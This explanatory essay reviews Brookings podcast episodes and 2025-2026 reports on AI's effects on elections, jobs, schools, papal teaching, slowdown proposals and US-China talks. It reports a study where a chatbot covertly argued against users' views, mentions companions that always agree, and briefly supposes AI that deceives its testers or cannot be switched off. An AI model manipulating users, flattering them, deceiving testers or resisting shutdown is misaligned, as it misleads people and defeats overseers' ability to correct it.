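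Tailoring messages appears to matter less than Wirtschafter assumed. In a separate British study of more than 42,000 people, personalizing the arguments did little, while including many facts helped, according to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026).

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The participants were also paid volunteers whose political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much time.

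A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. The researchers divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

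AI can be very persuasive once someone agrees to listen, but a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. A one-point shift could still decide a close election if a company used a chatbot this way on millions of users, although the experiment measured opinions on a policy, not votes.

The need to get voters' attention also limits how much money AI can save a campaign. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the tiny cost of generating the text would suggest.

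Voters are also starting conversations with AI themselves, which didn't come up in the 2024 interview. In a survey cited by Xinhua, one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1 percent considered AI their most credible source. Reassuringly, chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests consistently pushed back when asked about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud.

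## Guests on jobs, schools and whether to slow AI down

The five AI episodes released since June 2025 are mostly about how fast AI should enter offices, classrooms and the wider world. Molly Kinder thought workers still had some time to prepare. Rebecca Winthrop wanted to keep AI companions away from children until someone had shown the companions were safe. By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were themselves talking about a slowdown, and The Current discussed whether the United States could slow down without losing to China.

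### Jobs

In October 2025 Kinder and three researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale published *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. They found that AI had no discernible effect on the labor market as a whole in the almost three years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

They mainly looked at the mix of occupations. Using the government's monthly household survey, they calculated what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore the mix of November 2022. They made the same calculation for the early years of the computer and the internet. Kinder said in the December 2025 Brookings episode that the mix was changing at about the same pace as in those earlier periods.

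This method can show whether the labor market as a whole is in trouble, or whether the house is on fire, as Kinder put it, but it shows little about individual occupations. Translators could lose most of their clients without visibly changing the national figures, and the occupational mix stays the same if people keep their occupations but earn less. She also stressed that the study was not a forecast, because workplaces often take years to reorganize around a new technology.

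The job market had changed more for the youngest workers. Kinder thought AI was probably playing some part, since it had become good at the research, summarizing and drafting that new graduates do in office jobs. But she also blamed higher interest rates, an uncertain economy and earlier over-hiring by technology companies, and she wasn't sure the trouble had started after ChatGPT's release. She was more worried about the next few years, when AI agents would be able to carry out longer sequences of tasks. Her other research, with Brookings colleagues Mark Muro and Xavier Briggs, suggested AI could disrupt many white-collar jobs, though not overnight.

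Dews asked what people who already have jobs should do. Kinder advised them to get good at using AI, as she had, but didn't think they should have to cope alone. The United States spends heavily on college and very little on retraining, she said, and its safety net is weak. Few American employees have any say in how their employer uses AI. She admired Germany's works councils, through which staff and managers negotiate such changes. She said every German workplace has one, but employees have to elect a council and many small firms have none.

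### Schools

Winthrop, in the second half of the same episode, was less patient. She argued that people need to think well to manage AI at work, and that children learn to think partly by reading and writing. Most American students are in what she and Jenny Anderson call "passenger mode", doing the minimum. A chatbot that does their homework lets them do even less. School bans are easy to get around. One student told her that after their school banned ChatGPT, they switched to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and an AI friend on Snapchat.

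She compared AI to the first cars, which arrived before seat belts, speed limits and driving licenses. She said society was letting children use the technology to find out whether it was safe, and she wanted evidence of safety before children used it. She agreed with Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children, that nobody under 18 should use AI companions for now.

In January 2026, Winthrop returned with the report of her Global Task Force on AI and Education, *A new direction for students in an AI world: Prosper, prepare, protect*. Her team had spent a year on a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine how a project might fail while they can still change it. It consulted experts, teachers and families in 50 countries and concluded that the risks to students currently overshadow the benefits.

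Winthrop says the main risk is that students skip the effort and mistakes they learn from. Another is that an AI companion that always agrees with them changes what they expect of a friend. If a teenager complains about having to clean their room, a human friend might point out that everyone has to, while a chatbot's reply would be sympathetic. AI also damages trust in classrooms, because teachers suspect students haven't done their own work and students suspect teachers are handing out AI-made assignments.

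These mechanisms are plausible, but a pre-mortem looks for failures, so it tends to find them. Consultation is also a more reliable way to learn what people have noticed and fear than to measure how much students have learned. The conclusion that risks outweigh benefits is therefore a judgment. Winthrop's strongest support for it in the Brookings transcript is research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that earlier school technology hadn't improved results where whole systems adopted it.

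She was enthusiastic about some uses, such as letting students put on virtual reality glasses for ten minutes and move molecules around. AI can also help students with learning disabilities and show teachers where a student got stuck. The nonprofit SOLA uses it to help Afghan academics abroad make short WhatsApp lessons for girls whom the Taliban bar from secondary school. In nearly all of her positive examples, an educator has chosen the material.

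The report's three-part recommendation is in its title. Winthrop described the task as protecting students and preparing them at the same time, while still letting them benefit. The proposals she discussed fit the three words fairly well:

- **Prosper:** Teachers should lead developers in designing classroom tools, working with students in joint "design hubs".
- **Prepare:** Teachers need training, and families need help in getting children ready for a world full of AI.
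- **Protect:** School districts should agree on common standards for the products they buy, including a ban on selling students' data. Companies would have to respond because they want to sell to schools.

Kara Swisher, who questioned her, agreed with most of this but was more suspicious of the companies. She asked why schools kept getting "snookered", and said at the launch event that it wasn't in technology companies' interests to care about the consequences. If she is right, the buying standards matter more than the design hubs, because the standards don't depend on the companies' goodwill. Swisher also supports self-driving cars because there is data on their safety. That is a useful test of Winthrop's comparison with early cars, since AI in schools has nothing like the same record.

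Swisher also pressed her on accuracy, recalling a chatbot that had given Mars as the largest planet. Winthrop replied that an average free chatbot was about 70 percent accurate on a test of 57 subjects, and an expensive one about 85 percent. Those numbers were badly out of date. They closely match the scores OpenAI published in March 2023 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on MMLU, which also covers 57 subjects, and models had improved a great deal by 2026. Winthrop's larger argument still holds, because a student who knows little can't spot the remaining errors, and a more accurate chatbot is an even more tempting way to avoid learning.

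Rida Karim, a first-year university student who co-wrote the report, thought AI's effect depended on how students used it. A student learns nothing by asking a chatbot to write an essay on the Civil War, but might learn something by asking it to find the weak parts of their own thesis. Winthrop answered that "not everybody is Rida". Most students want to finish and move on, so advice on better prompts will mostly help the students who need it least.

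Winthrop was hopeful about politics because both parties worry about children. She described President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws as a ten-year ban on state regulation, with child safety as the one exception. The order contains no such ban. A budget bill had included one, but the Senate removed it in July 2025. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and called for a federal law that would override many of them but spare child safety rules. Swisher expected no national law on AI in schools, and thought careless adoption might lead to the outright bans other countries had tried.

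### Two popes on what AI is for

Kinder's June 2025 episode with Dews came after she spoke at a Vatican workshop that March. In *The unexpected visionary*, an essay from the same spring, she argued that asking what people would lose if AI took their jobs, as Pope Francis did, was better than asking whether it would. Catholic teaching treats work as a source of meaning and a way of contributing to the common good, while the leading AI companies are trying to build systems that could do almost all work.

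Kinder doubted that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would solve this, because it could replace wages but not the feeling of being useful or the hope that one's children will do better. Her argument is strong for jobs people value but weaker for jobs they do only for the money. She acknowledged that dignified work is already out of reach for millions, and that AI might free up time for care and creativity.

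Neither Francis nor Kinder wanted to stop AI. Kinder wanted companies to build a "genius in their pocket" for workers whom earlier technology had left behind. A home care worker, for example, could get live medical advice and translation. At the time, though, Americans with a bachelor's degree were twice as likely as those without one to use generative AI at work.

She also wanted workers to help decide how employers use AI, as Hollywood's writers did after their 2023 strike. The writers negotiated limits on AI without banning it. Few other workers can do the same, because union membership is as low as 1 percent in the occupations most exposed to generative AI.

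Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), released in May 2026. He signed the 42,000-word letter on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution. In June, Wirtschafter discussed it on The Current with Nicol Turner Lee and Elham Tabassi, neither of whom is Catholic.

Tabassi focused on Leo's contrast between two building projects in the Bible. At the Tower of Babel, people who share one language build a single tower to secure power. In the book of Nehemiah, different groups each rebuild a section of Jerusalem's wall. Tabassi took the lesson to be about who controls AI. She said Leo objects to a few people at the top owning and directing the tower, not to its height. She also pointed to Leo's statement that AI is not "inherently evil" but also "never neutral".

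Turner Lee read the encyclical as a warning about exploitation. She welcomed Leo's language of colonization because AI companies take people's data and give them little say over how it is used. She connected this to the biased decisions on credit and health care that had worried her in 2023, and to Leo's apology for slavery. She said that an apology doesn't undo the damage, and that data from an unequal society will carry that society's bias into AI. She wanted the people AI affects to help build it and to have a way to reverse its wrong decisions.

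She was also uneasy about the launch, where Anthropic had a seat beside the pope while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may not share the Vatican's goals. She suggested the Vatican could refuse a platform to companies that don't meet its ethical standards.

Both guests thought the encyclical would influence conversations more than laws. In the Brookings transcript, Tabassi contrasts it with the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, which she expected to apply in full from August. The EU then postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Tabassi hoped Leo would at least change an American debate dominated by "winning the race", so that people would also ask what AI would do for them.

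### Whether to slow AI down

That debate changed abruptly in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as TheWrap reported. On 9 September, Scribner's *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) found large obstacles to every proposed remedy. A few days later, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments on slowing development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses those commitments.

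Trump and Xi Jinping's planned meeting in late September was also a diplomatic deadline. Hendrix moderated a panel discussion in Washington about two weeks before the planned meeting (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*).

Thomas Wright's episode with Tabassi and Kyle Chan came out around 21 September. Brookings described it as a discussion of runaway AI, government regulation and the race with China, and asked whether fears for humanity's survival were overshadowing more immediate threats. The published summary doesn't give the guests' answers, but both had spoken or written about parts of the subject earlier in the year.

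In June, Tabassi had told Wirtschafter that no technology is free of errors or risk. She therefore wanted developers to design systems to be trustworthy from the start, then add safeguards and test whether they worked. She said AI is "not a technology problem with a governance footnote", because what it does depends on who operates it and in what setting. The White House had announced voluntary testing of the most advanced models shortly before the recording, and she doubted that the testing could stop a release.

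Her approach works well for harms that people can notice and correct, such as a biased lending system. It is harder to apply to a system that deceives its testers or that nobody can switch off, because there might be no chance to correct the mistake. Anyone who agrees with Tabassi that risk is unavoidable, and also thinks a single failure could be final, has good reason to want more time.

In the same June conversation, Turner Lee supported checking dangerous models but feared that a government with sole oversight of them could use them for surveillance and to identify people it considers outsiders. A slowdown that gave officials control of the most powerful systems would also carry this risk.

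Chan studies the other half of the September question. In April he testified to Congress on the American and Chinese approaches to AI, published as Chan (2026), *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. In June he discussed whether "race" is the right word on The Beijing Brief, in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026). This matters because an American pause on the most advanced models might hand China a victory if the two governments want the same thing from AI, but need not if they want different things.

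### The arguments about China

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called it "complete BS" that the United States must run as fast as possible because China won't slow down. American export controls give his view some support because they limit China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and a country with a lead in computing power has room for some caution.

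The best reply is that a country can easily lose its lead in AI and would struggle to verify that a rival had paused. Inspectors can count the chips in a data center far more easily than they can find out what the chips are training. In August, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, including Tabassi, described the United States and China as moving further apart on how to govern AI (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

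Low trust makes an agreement difficult, but both countries still face the danger of an AI system that its own engineers can't control, whichever one builds it. The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank, argued before a planned round of official talks that the two governments needed to discuss the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

By November, the talks had led to a formal AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for emergency communication about incidents, the subject of Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). This is a much smaller step than a joint slowdown, which is supposed to make incidents less likely rather than help the countries respond to them.

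### Existential risk and who should act on it

Brookings also asked scholars from across the institution to respond to the September warnings. Their responses, collected in *Is the AI existential threat real*, cover the risks of AI and the regulation needed to prevent them. Long before September, scholars were already arguing at Brookings about how much attention the most extreme risks deserve.

An earlier Brookings article, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, welcomed policymakers' shift in focus away from existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, because time and money were limited and other dangers were more urgent. But it urged them to understand existential risk before AI matched or surpassed human abilities.

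The case for putting present harms first is that they have identifiable victims and known remedies. Someone refused a loan by a biased system needs help now, and a government that can't enforce its lending laws is unlikely to manage a superintelligent machine. The case for acting early on existential risk is that proof could come too late. People who build these systems are among those warning of it, which is some evidence that the danger is real, though they may overestimate the power of their own work.

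People who wanted action still disagreed about who should take it. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2026) argued in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* that AI leaders should look for solutions themselves instead of passing the problem to politicians. The companies know their systems best and can act without waiting for Congress. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

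Tom Wheeler took the opposite view. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he wanted to make sure that AI companies' decisions served the public interest. A law could bind every American developer, so none would fall behind the others by being careful. It couldn't bind developers in China, so the answer to Wright's question depends partly on what the new dialogue achieves.
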